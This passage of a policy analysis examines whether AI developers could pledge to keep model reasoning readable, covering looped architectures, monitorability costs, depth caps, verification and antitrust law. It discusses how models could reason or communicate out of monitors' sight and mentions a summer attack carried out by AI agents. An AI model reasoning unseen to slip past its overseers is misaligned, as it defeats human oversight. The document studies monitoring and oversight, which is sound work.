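OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, defended Astra by writing that the depth of its computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim explains that depth measures how far a model can reason before it has to write something down. GPT-4, from 2023, could not get far in one pass, so a model that gets at most twice as far should still have to write down much of its reasoning. Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses loops. According to Kahn, Pachocki and several colleagues said that OpenAI had limited its use of loops to keep the reasoning legible.

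Astral Codex Ten argues that, for a monitor, it makes no difference whether a developer adds depth by looping layers or by stacking new ones. GPT-2 had 48 layers and GPT-3 had 96, and hardly anyone objected as the number grew. OpenAI never published the figure for GPT-4, but suppose it was 120, which would give Astra an effective depth of at most 240. If a harmful plan took 1,000 layers of processing, a 120-layer model would have to write down intermediate results eight times, and a 240-layer model four times.

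This seems right, but depth measures the number of steps, not how much the model does in each. OpenAI has pointed out that larger models have more opportunity to reason inside the network instead of in text. If Astra's layers are larger than GPT-4's, its 240 steps could accomplish more than twice what GPT-4's 120 did. OpenAI is also outsiders' only source for the number.

Most of the critics were less worried about Astra than about its successors. Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent AI safety researcher, said that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Kahn found several experts who feared that OpenAI would make loops normal and that other companies would copy and extend the technique. Under the assumed figures, only three more doublings would take a 240-layer model to 1,920 layers, enough to complete the 1,000-layer plan without writing a word. Daniel Kokotajlo,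 who runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further", others might, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability, with careful technical specifications.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that OpenAI seemed to be breaking "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry", but no company had committed to such a line. The closest thing to a commitment was the 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues, who included Pachocki and researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It recommended that developers create good tests of monitorability, publish the results with each model and consider them when deciding what to train and release. It said that a developer considering a design without a monitorable chain of thought "might consider whether to proceed" and then document the decision. Korbak and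 colleagues also accepted that a developer could reasonably give up a little monitorability for a large improvement in a model's behaviour.

The Frontier Model Forum went slightly further in January 2026. It advised developers to prefer, "all else equal", designs that need written steps for long reasoning until researchers can learn as much from a model's internal states. OpenAI can argue that Astra is still such a design, though it is twice as deep as GPT-4. OpenAI followed one of the position paper's main recommendations by publishing its test results. But its safety overview did not mention the architecture, so readers could not learn from it how the company had weighed performance against monitorability.

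### How large is the monitorability tax?

The best measurement comes from a study that OpenAI published in December 2025. The company trained a family of models, the largest with about a hundred times as much initial training as the smallest, and let each reason for shorter or longer periods. A small model that reasoned for longer could match a large model that answered quickly, and it was easier to monitor, but it needed more computing power for each answer. If a developer instead used that extra power to let the large model reason for longer, the model would give slightly better answers but be much harder to monitor.

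On this evidence, the tax looks acceptable. But OpenAI trained each model only once, so chance may have affected the comparison, and it tested them on mathematics, science and coding, which are close to what they were trained on. It also ignored the extra time customers would have to wait. More importantly for a pledge, none of the comparisons involved a model built to reason without words. The study roughly measures the tax on moving reasoning from a large network into text, but a developer that gives up loops may be giving up something much more valuable.

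The figures for looped models are less reliable. Kahn mentions unnamed studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing power. If that held for commercial models, a developer that refused to use loops would need two to ten times as much computing power as its rivals. The median guess in Delaney and colleagues' informal survey was also tenfold, which does little to support the upper figure because the survey was about fully unreadable reasoning at the time of human-level AI. Astra reportedly uses loops in only part of its network, and the gain from this limited use could be far smaller.

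If the report about Astra is accurate, OpenAI found some looping worthwhile even though it had publicly committed itself to monitoring chains of thought. This suggests that avoiding looping entirely would sacrifice some performance. OpenAI also kept the looping to a modest depth, which could mean either that further loops offered little or that it was unwilling to lose more monitorability.

Besides requiring more computing power, readable reasoning can weaken a company's lead, because rivals can train cheap imitations on a leading model's written reasoning. Hiding some of that reasoning inside the network helps protect the lead. But readable reasoning is also useful to the company that owns the model. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an American think tank, told Kahn that investigators could piece together the July attack on Hugging Face partly because they could read the agents'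 chains of thought. A developer that expects to investigate its own accidents should subtract that benefit from the tax.

Research might also lower the tax. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to keep information about its eventual output in its chain of thought, without telling it what a monitor will look for. The method improved ordinary models on three benchmarks and substantially restored monitorability in models that the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. None of those models had lost monitorability through loops, though, so the method may not help where the reasoning is never written out.

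The evidence therefore fits both a tax of a few percent and one of 900 percent. For a company that would spend $10 billion a year running unreadable models, a 10 percent tax would add $1 billion a year. If readable models needed three times as much computing power, they would add $20 billion, and at ten times as much they would add $90 billion.

### Who would have to agree

In a policy paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Delaney and colleagues consider three ways to preserve readable reasoning: a voluntary agreement among companies, domestic rules, or an international agreement. They argue that which one is needed depends on how the tax compares with the benefit to society.

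The five-developer example from the section on thresholds shows why. There, each developer that kept its models readable raised every developer's payoff by 2, including its own, at a cost to itself of 5. Here the cost can vary, and each developer that keeps its models readable also provides a benefit of 20 to the public.

| Cost to each adopter | What the developers would do | What could keep reasoning readable |
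|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 | Each adopts the rule for its own sake | Good information |
| 2 to 10 | Each prefers to stay out, but all gain if all adopt | An agreement between the companies |
| 10 to 30 | Each loses even if all adopt | A law |
| More than 30 | Each loses, and by more than everyone else gains | Nothing, since the rule isn't worth its cost |

A conditional pledge is useful mainly in the second row. If the tax is close to zero, developers only need to know that, and a public test could show it. If the tax is very large, companies would lose money even if everyone cooperated, so no condition about rivals could make the pledge attractive. A large tax also makes cheating more profitable. One of the paper's authors has guessed, without much confidence, that coordination would probably fail if unreadable designs were more than about three times as efficient as readable ones.

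Whether domestic rules are enough depends on where the rivals are. Suppose restraint costs each developer 9, and only three of the five developers are in the country that passes the law. Each of the three gets a benefit of 6 from their combined restraint, for a net loss of 3. If the law covered all five, each would have a net gain of 1. The public would still benefit from the law, but the three companies would have good reason to lobby against it unless their government brought the other two in. Competition for customers would worsen their position.

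Governments can also act before anyone knows the size of the tax. Under a European Union code of practice, the reporting that Korbak and colleagues recommended is filed with the EU's AI Office, according to The Next Web. Delaney and colleagues recommend several other steps that would do little harm whether the tax turned out to be tiny or enormous. Developers would improve their monitorability tests and publish the results, governments would prepare ways to verify compliance, and outside researchers would look for ways to monitor new designs in case readable reasoning disappears anyway.

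*On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, the source of the guess at a threefold limit, reaches no firm conclusion about the whole effort. It suggests that trying to preserve readable reasoning is probably worthwhile but carries a real risk of backfiring. Its top research priorities are finding out how efficient unreadable designs are and making readable ones more efficient.

The tax will probably change after developers sign. It might rise from 3 in the first year to 12 once somebody discovers a better way to train looped models, and signatories that joined willingly would then want to leave. They could agree in advance to review the pledge if the tax passed a certain level, but each company would measure the tax on its own models and benefit from exaggerating it. It would help to sign early, while no company knows who will make the discovery, because a developer that already had an excellent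 unreadable model would be much harder to recruit.

### Banning a design or testing the result

A pledge on architecture would read something like "we will not build models that can reason at length unseen". Its effect would depend largely on how the drafters define the forbidden designs. A ban on loops would rule out Astra, if the reports are right, but would allow an ordinary model with 1,000 layers, which could reason unseen for far longer. A cap at twice GPT-4's depth would allow Astra and forbid the 1,000-layer model. The cap is the better rule because people are worried about the unseen reasoning.

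Drafters could base such a cap on opaque serial depth, Google DeepMind's measure of roughly the longest chain of computation a model can carry out without passing through readable text. In the four-layer example, the loop raises the depth from four steps to eight. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommends that companies report this depth for all their most capable models, perhaps as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth. A pledge could then forbid any model with more than, say, three times the depth of a named public model. This baseline would stay fixed, and companies could state the multiple without publishing their designs.

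Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, is also concerned about agents that exchange internal numbers instead of messages in words. Some ways of doing this could let agents communicate unseen while hardly increasing the depth of any model, so the pledge would need a rule, separate from the depth cap, that agents communicate in readable text.

In a pledge on outcomes, developers would promise to deploy only models that they can still monitor. OpenAI has made a one-sided version of this pledge by promising not to let monitoring degrade "beyond a limit", but it has not specified the limit. The researchers who debated a ban on neuralese in August 2026 disagreed mainly about which kind of pledge to prefer.

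Those who favoured a pledge about outcomes argued that architecture matters only because it affects monitoring. If a looped model turns out to be easy to oversee, perhaps because researchers have learned to read its internal states, there is no reason to forbid it. People who disagree about how dangerous unreadable designs are could therefore accept the same test. An outcome pledge would also cover dangers that an architecture pledge would miss, since ordinary models may get better at unwritten reasoning as they grow. A developer that failed the test could either improve its monitoring or undo whatever had made the model harder to monitor.

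The main reply was that a company would be arguing over the results after it had already paid for the model. Undoing a design choice then could mean repeating the whole training run, so the company would probably settle for a partial repair.

A second objection was that a test can check only for the kinds of misbehaviour its designers have thought of. People who read chains of thought sometimes notice things they weren't looking for, and a model could pass every test even if its chains of thought no longer revealed such things.

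The evidence might also arrive too late. A new design could have little immediate effect but make unwritten reasoning improve faster with each generation. Suppose a model's score for unwritten reasoning starts at 100 and normally rises by 10 percent per generation, but by 20 percent with the new design. After one generation, the scores are 110 and 120, a gap that a noisy test could easily miss. After four generations, they are about 146 and 207. By then, the company has built its tools and expertise around the new design. A defender of the outcome approach answered that getting a design withdrawn after clear proof of harm is easier than stopping it on suspicion, which is true if the proof comes in time.

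The architecture version, which sets a maximum depth, also leaves much less room for dispute than a version based on test results, although the companies would still have to trust one another's figures. This matters more for a conditional pledge than for a promise one company makes by itself, where a disputed result affects only that company. If five companies have made their restraint depend on one another's, a dispute over one model could release all five, and a signatory that wanted to leave would have every reason to interpret a rival's ambiguous result as a breach.

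A pledge could also combine the two versions by capping depth and letting a developer exceed the cap only after showing that monitors can oversee the deeper model as well as a shallower one. That way, the cap would not permanently block safer methods that have not yet been invented. But the developer would have to train some deeper models to produce this evidence, so the pledge would need an exception for small experiments.

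Some participants preferred a commitment to publish monitorability results without having to reach a minimum score. Companies would have less reason to manipulate a score that could not block a release, and an outside body could check their methods. The commitment would not directly restrict anyone, but the published results would show whether monitorability was falling across the industry and how urgently developers needed a firmer pledge.

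Whichever form the pledge takes, its drafters have to decide whether it covers models that a company uses only internally. These may be the most capable and least familiar models, and companies increasingly use them to build their successors. The outcome proposal in the August debate was specifically about internal use. Redwood Research wants reporting to include research prototypes that match the best public models from six months earlier, partly because a company can abandon an unsuitable design more easily at that stage.

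Readable reasoning also helps only if somebody reads it and acts on it. One participant in the debate doubted that, after the summer's incidents, developers could claim to be monitoring their models adequately. According to Hashim, many people have argued that OpenAI could have stopped the attack on Hugging Face much sooner if it had monitored its agents' chains of thought better. A pledge that preserved readable text but required no monitoring could be fairly easy to keep and achieve very little.

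### What full understanding would add

The costs described so far come from the weak legibility rule, which requires reasoning to stay readable. The strong rule, which would let a system act only on plans that humans fully understand, would also take up people's time. Suppose a company's agents produce 10,000 substantial plans a day, and an expert needs two hours to understand each one. The company would need 2,500 experts working eight-hour days. If next year's agents produced twice as many plans, it would need 5,000.

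The weak rule could become easier to comply with as engineers find cheaper ways to train readable models. The strong rule would tend to become harder to comply with as AI improves, because faster agents produce more plans and more capable agents produce plans that are harder to understand. Under the strong rule, for example, Anthropic's engineers could no longer let Claude write most of the company's code unless they took the time to understand all of it.

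Other AI systems could explain the plans and save the experts some time. But the experts would then understand only the explanation, which might leave out what they needed to know. To be sure it was complete, they would have to check it against the plan, which would use up much of the time saved.

The strong rule would block some plans no matter how much a company spent. If an AI system designed a chip that worked well for reasons no engineer could explain, a company bound by the rule could not let the system send it for manufacture, while a rival outside the pledge could start selling it. In the five-developer example, a strong rule that covered everything would probably cost each company more than 10, so they would refuse it even if all their rivals agreed.

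A narrower rule might be affordable. If it applied to only one plan in a hundred, the company in the example would need 25 experts instead of 2,500. But somebody would have to pick out the dangerous plans before anyone had understood them. Drafters could avoid relying on that judgement by listing types of action, such as changing an AI system's own training or switching off its monitors, and requiring that humans fully understand any plan that involves one.

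## Could rivals tell whether such a pledge was being kept?

Signatories to a pledge to keep AI reasoning readable would need evidence of compliance at three points. Before the pledge takes effect, each has to know that the others' models already comply, or it might end up the only one restricting its AI. While the pledge is in force, each needs regular signs that nothing has changed. Before ending it, they need evidence strong enough that they won't give up a working agreement by mistake. They need to know only enough about rivals' models, and early enough, to keep anyone from gaining by cheating.

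### How soon is soon enough?

Suppose, as in the original payoff table, that a developer gets 3 points a month while everyone complies, 4 while it cheats undetected and 1 once the pledge has collapsed. The pledge has no end date, but the developer cares less about later months. Each month counts δ (delta) times as much as the month before, so if δ is 0.9, a point next month is worth 0.9 points today and a point the month after is worth 0.81.

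A developer that always complies gets 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ). One that cheats gets 4 a month for the *m* months before its rivals find out and 1 a month after that, which adds up to (4 − 3δᵐ)/(1 − δ) after discounting. Complying is at least as good when δᵐ is 1/3 or more.

| | Always comply | Cheat, found after 3 months | Cheat, found after 6 months | Cheat, found after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
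| **δ = 0.9** | 30 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 31.5 |
| **δ = 0.7** | 10 | 9.9 | 12.2 | 13.2 |

Rivals therefore have about ten months to discover a breach if δ is 0.9, but only three if it is 0.7. A developer might have a low δ because it is impatient or because it thinks the race will soon be over, so rivals have to detect cheating sooner in a faster race. For example, a developer that sees a 30 percent chance each month that somebody will take a decisive lead and make the pledge irrelevant should give next month only 70 percent of the weight it gives this month.

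Months of undetected cheating start to matter when the developer begins to benefit, which is usually after it has trained the model. If rivals discover a forbidden design before then, the developer gains very little from cheating.

### What developers could disclose

Developers already publish some of the evidence that rivals would need. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, from November 2026, Davies and Bearman recommend that developers regularly report five indicators. They started with 21 candidates from research papers, company reports and other sources. Each was scored from 1 to 5 on how informative it is, whether there is a good way to measure it, whether outsiders can verify it, how easily a developer can collect it, and how realistic it is that developers would agree to publish it. Davies and Bearman then chose the best candidate for each of the five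 conditions that monitoring depends on, rather than the five highest scorers.

They also audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. All three companies got the same marks.

| Indicator | What a developer would disclose | How well outsiders can verify it (out of 5) | Current disclosure by all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Raw chains of thought and relevant design details, to approved outsiders | 5 for access, 3 for architecture | Partial |
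| Naturalness | How easily a person can follow the reasoning, from 0 to 4 | 4 | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Results of several tests of whether the text reflects the real reasoning | 4 | Partial |
| Detection | The share of harmful actions that get past the monitor | 3 | Partial |
| Uplift | How much a monitor gains from reading the chain of thought as well as watching actions | 2 | Full |

Outsiders would find it hardest to verify the only indicator that all three companies disclose fully. Access to raw chains of thought scored highest of the candidates, at 22 out of 25, partly because outsiders cannot reproduce the other results without it. Architecture scored only 17, but Davies and Bearman added it because a model could keep writing out its reasoning after it stopped needing to.

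A model's written reasoning can misrepresent how it reached its answer in different ways, so checking its faithfulness takes several tests. A tester can plant a hint and see whether the reasoning mentions using it, or alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. To check for hidden codes, the tester can reword the reasoning without changing its meaning, because a model that relied on the exact words would then do worse.

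Some important facts scored too low to make the list. Training that puts pressure on the chain of thought, the best-documented cause of disguised reasoning, got full marks for informativeness but only 1 for verifiability, since outsiders can't see how a company trains its models. Rivals would largely have to trust a company that pledged not to train this way. The scores are rough, because two people assigned and reviewed them, and about ten researchers were asked only about the leading candidates.

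Davies and Bearman argue that shared disclosure could reassure developers about their rivals as well as inform the public. Most leading developers seem to value readable reasoning, but each may hesitate to make sacrifices for it without assurance that its competitors are doing the same. Regular reports from every developer would provide that assurance, which could be enough to secure cooperation in an assurance game.

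They caution that OpenAI disclosed Astra's decline in monitorability, attracted a lot of criticism and released the model anyway. Damage to a company's reputation may therefore be too weak a penalty on its own. A conditional pledge would add a stronger one, the loss of rivals' restraint, but would also give a company a reason to hide a bad result. OpenAI was candid about Astra when no agreement depended on the figures, which is only weak evidence that it would be as candid when one did.

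Davies and Bearman deliberately let developers choose their own tests, partly so that nobody can train a model to pass one particular test. But this also makes the disclosures harder to use as triggers, because the companies use different tasks and definitions, and outsiders can't easily compare their scores. If Anthropic reported a naturalness score of 3.4 and OpenAI 3.1, the difference might come entirely from the tests. Signatories would need at least one common test, preferably with questions that an outside body kept secret and changed regularly.

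### Why a design may be easier to certify than a score

A cap on opaque serial depth, the longest computation a model can do without an interpretable step, would avoid some of these problems. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah introduced the measure in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) and released a free tool that calculates an upper limit on it for any neural network.

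The difficulty is deciding which steps count as interpretable. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose counting a step if the model first learned to produce that kind of output by imitating material humans can understand, such as text or computer code. The developer must also not have added new kinds of output, such as lists of internal numbers, or modified the model to use ordinary words as a code for something else.

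A standard language model has an estimated depth of roughly L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17), where L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token, and S is the length of the text in tokens. The formula uses logarithms because a computer can add many pairs of numbers at once, so doubling how many numbers it has to add takes only one extra step.

A model with 100 layers, a d of 16,384 and a text of about a million tokens has a depth of 100 × (56 + 20 + 17), or 9,300, since the two logarithms are 14 and 20. Doubling d would raise this only to 9,700, but looping through every layer twice would raise it to 18,600. If the model could pass its internal numbers back to itself 1,000 times without writing anything readable, its depth would be 9.3 million. Among open-weight models with a written chain of thought, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth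 above 17,000, so a cap could leave room for ordinary growth and still exclude the designs that worry people most.

Assessors can work out this figure from the design, the training plan and how the developer intends to run the model, without having to agree on which tasks to set or how hard to push the model to hide its reasoning. They can also do this before training starts, when the developer has gained nothing from a breach and can still change the design cheaply.

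Redwood Research thinks outsiders could verify the figure without seeing the design. They would interview employees, and anyone who knew the company's figure was false could tell them privately. Redwood also wants outside experts to review the evidence on monitorability about every six months, and possibly whenever a new method greatly increases depth. With the payoffs above, a check every six months would be frequent enough if δ were 0.9 but not if it were 0.7.

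A low depth does not prove that a model's reasoning is readable. Depth stays the same if the chain of thought turns into gibberish during training, or if the model learns to do several steps of reasoning in one pass. Sheffield and colleagues accept this limitation because assessors can settle the depth in advance, and they want companies to report it alongside tests of monitorability.

Unusual designs could still cause arguments. DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model, repeatedly revises a whole block of text instead of writing one token after another. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculated its depth as 28.6 times that of a comparable ordinary model if the information passing between revisions is unreadable, but only 1.1 times if it is readable. A cap at three times the ordinary model's depth would therefore allow or forbid DiffusionGemma depending on whether that information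 was judged readable. The signatories would need to appoint someone to decide such cases before a company spent money on the design.

### What evaluators inside the companies can see

Rivals would be more likely to believe these figures if the evaluators now working inside AI companies had checked them. At OpenAI, Apollo Research can study selected unreleased models and, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, send questions to versions saved partway through training. It can also see the reasoning recorded during some training runs. Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and set its own priorities within it. With such access, evaluators could find an unreadable model before any customer used it.

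Checking a pledge also requires confirming that a developer has no other model that breaks the rules, which is much harder. Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and METR's first assessment covers a single training run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. Even if all three did their work perfectly, they could miss a forbidden model that OpenAI was training elsewhere.

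METR has broader access at Anthropic, but not to model architecture, which is what a depth cap would limit. Davies and Bearman note that Anthropic would "generally seek" to share architectural information that was highly relevant to a risk assessment, although the company worries about leaks. A pledge to cap depth would presumably make information about depth highly relevant.

Redwood's alternative, interviewing employees, would be difficult under OpenAI's current terms. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve the company before discussing anything substantial. An engineer could therefore hardly report a hidden model in confidence. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, also complained that no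 assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. CNA reported that METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, and a pledge could make these a condition of membership.

Secrecy about the evidence may matter less for a pledge than for public debate. METR could publish its main conclusions despite Anthropic's redactions. Similarly, if the signatories of a pledge trusted the assessor, a short statement that a rival's models were all below the cap could be enough for them. They could choose the assessor jointly, so that no company picked its own.

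Even with generous access, evaluators may not reach a clear answer. METR said much of the redacted evidence at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it. Evaluators also have far more material than they can read. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records. One of them said the agents' results were often incomplete, wrong or overconfident, Mother Jones reported.

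All of these checks assume that the developer mostly cooperates. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use, including chain-of-thought monitorability. Some commercial technology already exists for most of them, but Ansari found none adequate against a highly capable state that ran the models itself and wanted to deceive inspectors. Embedded evaluators might therefore support a pledge among American companies, but they would be much less convincing in an agreement between the United States and China.

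### When nobody has cheated

Since the evidence will often be ambiguous, a pledge that ends at the first suspicion will probably end by mistake. Suppose an assessor checks five honest developers every month, and each check has a 2 percent chance of wrongly suggesting a breach. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 10 percent a month and 70 percent over a year.

False alarms also make honest developers more likely to cheat. If the pledge has a 10 percent chance of collapsing each month whatever a developer does, the developer expects to gain less from complying. In the detection example, this is equivalent to multiplying δ by 0.9, so a δ of 0.9 becomes 0.81 and the time rivals have to discover a real breach falls from ten months to five.

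A flawed definition can cause a false alarm as easily as a faulty test can. Sheffield and colleagues measured an unusually high depth for the number of layers in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. They attribute this to their definition, because the extra depth comes from long sequences of very small calculations that use little computing power. Under a strict cap on depth, the company might appear to have broken the pledge even if its model was no better at hiding its reasoning than models under the cap. Drafters could find some of these problems in advance by testing their definition on open-weight models.

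Requiring a second, independent check before anyone acts would cut the yearly chance that the pledge collapses by mistake from 70 percent to about 2 percent. But if both checks used the same flawed definition, the second would repeat the first one's mistake. A second check also takes time. If rivals have three months to discover a breach and the first check takes two, as it usually does, they have only one month left to confirm it.

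### Responses short of ending the pledge

The signatories could agree on milder responses for cases where the evidence is uncertain.

| Response to a suspicious result | If the developer cheated | If it was a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| End the pledge immediately | The cheat loses its rivals' restraint at once | Everyone loses a working agreement |
| Ask for an explanation and investigate | The cheat keeps its advantage during the inquiry | The developer loses some staff time |
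| Suspend the pledge for a fixed period | The cheat loses its rivals' restraint for that period | Everyone loses the benefits for that period |
| Stop the developer from using the suspected model during the inquiry | The cheat loses its advantage at once | One innocent developer loses some business |

A short suspension of the pledge can deter cheating if rivals detect breaches quickly. A developer that cheats gains 1 point a month while the breach is hidden and loses 2 points a month during a suspension. If δ is 0.9 and rivals discover the breach after three months, a two-month suspension makes cheating unprofitable. Each company would then lose about 4 points from a false alarm, compared with 20 if the pledge ended permanently.

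If δ is 0.7, the suspension would have to last nine months to deter the same breach, so a mistake would do almost as much harm as ending the pledge. But if rivals discovered the breach after one month, a one-month suspension would be enough even with δ at 0.7. Signatories can therefore be more forgiving when they detect breaches quickly. If detection is slow and the race is fast, they have to choose between a harsh penalty and one too weak to deter the breach.

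A suspension suits some restrictions better than others. Companies could publish fewer safety reports for two months and then resume, but a company that used the time to train an unreadable model would not want to discard it afterwards. For a rule requiring legible models, it would be better to bar the developer from using the suspected model until assessors had investigated. The assessors could then take longer, because the developer would no longer be gaining from any breach.

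Rivals might abuse this rule by making accusations just before a competitor's big release. To limit this, the pledge could let only the jointly chosen assessor order a stop, and require the assessor to lift the stop after a set time unless it had found more evidence. If the assessor confirmed a breach, the developer could withdraw the model and remain a member. The other members could drop the restriction only if the developer refused to withdraw the model.

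## Could the pledge be made binding, and would competition law allow it?

A developer that breaks a public pledge may lose only goodwill, and it can avoid even that by rewriting the pledge first, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause. Rivals would trust a pledge more if breaking it carried a legal or financial penalty. But the terms that would make it trustworthy could also get its signatories sued under competition law.

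Suppose five developers sign a contract that caps how much unreadable reasoning their models may do. The contract requires them to report breaches to one another, admit inspectors and pay a penalty for cheating. These terms would reassure each developer that the others will comply, but they would also help a prosecutor prove that five competitors had agreed to limit what they sell. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, the legal researcher Felstead (2026) describes this as the real difficulty for a coordinated pause. Any pledge that depends on rivals' commitments faces a similar problem.

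### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, prohibits every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts forbid only unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds of agreement, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, as illegal "per se", whatever the justification.

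If five bakers agreed to sell no more than 1,000 loaves a day each, a court would condemn the agreement without asking why they made it. But if they agreed to share the cost of testing a new oven, the court would consider whether customers were likely to gain.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce competition law, but state attorneys general, customers and other companies can also sue. Developers would therefore remain at risk even if both federal agencies agreed not to act against them. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, so customers who proved that a pledge had cost them $1 billion could collect $3 billion.

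Safety is not a reliable defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to poor work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It held that Congress had decided in favour of competition, and that an industry could not exempt itself by arguing that competition was too dangerous.

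This ruling is a problem for a conditional pledge. A company that promises to restrict only if its rivals do, because it would otherwise lose customers, is arguing that competition makes its products less safe. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks that fall mostly on outsiders, but a company could not count on that. Specialists disagree about how far the ruling extends. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, one respondent thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate safety cooperation. Another thought the engineers' case arguably prevents courts from weighing safety against lost competition at all.

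### From voluntary pausing to a legal duty

*Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 GovAI paper by Alaga and Schuett, sets out the best-developed scheme for a coordinated pause. Developers would test their most advanced models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and releasing it, and the other developers would stop work on similar models. Everyone would resume once researchers had analysed the danger and the safeguards met an agreed standard. The paper describes four versions of the scheme, and Felstead has assessed the antitrust risk of each.

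| Version | What holds developers to it | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | A separate contract between each developer and the same auditor | Uncertain |
| Formal agreement | One contract among the developers, with penalties | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | None |

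A developer can safely pause on its own because Section 1 applies only to agreements. Companies may watch and copy one another, as long as each decides for itself. This protects a developer that keeps its models readable and hopes others will follow. A conditional promise is harder to classify, because "we will if you will" resembles an offer and a rival's public reply of "then we will too" resembles an acceptance. An unconditional promise is therefore the safest legally, but it also gives rivals the least reason to follow.

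In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a careful rival and start assisting it. Felstead argues that a promise merely to stop competing could count as a one-sided decision rather than an agreement. But OpenAI could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent, and the resulting arrangement might be an illegal agreement to limit output.

Alaga and Schuett prefer the shared auditor to the other private arrangements. Each developer would let the auditor test all its frontier models and tell the other developers if one failed. It would also need the auditor's permission to resume paused work. Alaga and Schuett suspect that separate contracts with a third party would avoid the antitrust problem, but say they are not experts on antitrust. Felstead is less confident, because one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market.

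Recent cases about pricing software support his doubts. A supplier that sells the same software to competing hotels can help them keep prices high even if the hotels have no contract with one another. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that two American appeals courts made liability depend on whether such software pools competitors' private information. An auditor that used every developer's private results to decide when each could proceed might raise a similar concern. An auditor that revealed only whether a model had passed would probably be safer.

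Felstead also raises the possibility of treating the auditor as a standard-setting body. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge such bodies, and joint research ventures, under the rule of reason. If they notify the government, the Act can also limit damages to the actual loss, which would be $1 billion rather than $3 billion in the example above. However, the Act's definition of a joint venture excludes agreements that restrict the supply of products, and its protection for standard-setting bodies does not cover the companies that take part in them. Felstead suggests that Congress add an exception for temporary pauses with a specific safety trigger and a transparent review.

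### Is a rule about reasoning a limit on output?

Felstead, Alaga and Schuett all write about pauses, not about rules on how models reason. The argument below therefore relies on analogy, and no court has tested it.

A legibility rule looks milder than a pause because its signatories would give up only certain ways of building a model. They could still train as many models as they liked, release them whenever they chose and charge any price. Such a rule resembles a product standard, such as an agreement among toymakers not to use lead paint. Courts usually judge product standards under the rule of reason, because they can help customers by making products safer or easier to compare.

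But competitors can also use a safety standard to exclude a better product. In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, recruited people to join a fire safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit. The Supreme Court refused to give them antitrust immunity in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), and pointed out that agreeing on a product standard implicitly means agreeing not to make or buy certain products. A ban on looped models would be such an agreement, and the banned design may be cheaper to run.

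The higher the monitorability tax, the more the rule resembles a limit on output. If readable models need 10 percent more computing power, a company with a fixed number of chips can serve about 9 percent fewer requests. If they need ten times as much, it can serve 90 percent fewer. A court that was not concerned about the rule in the first case might find it hard to distinguish from the bakers' quota in the second. The strong legibility rule would limit output even more.

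A pledge to deploy only models that pass a monitoring test lets developers choose any design, so it is less restrictive than a depth cap, which rules some out. But a failed test could keep a finished model off the market, as a pause would. A depth cap avoids that problem if developers know the limit before they start.

Careful wording would reduce the legal risk a little. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide, contrasts a promise to slow down collectively with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. A legibility pledge could similarly state that each signatory decides alone what to build and when to release it. The legally safest version would be a certificate for readable models that any developer could earn and that left developers free to sell uncertified models. Customers who wanted models they could monitor would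 then know which to buy, and a court could weigh that as a benefit to competition. But a developer could still sell unreadable models to customers who did not want to monitor them.

### What the enforcers have said

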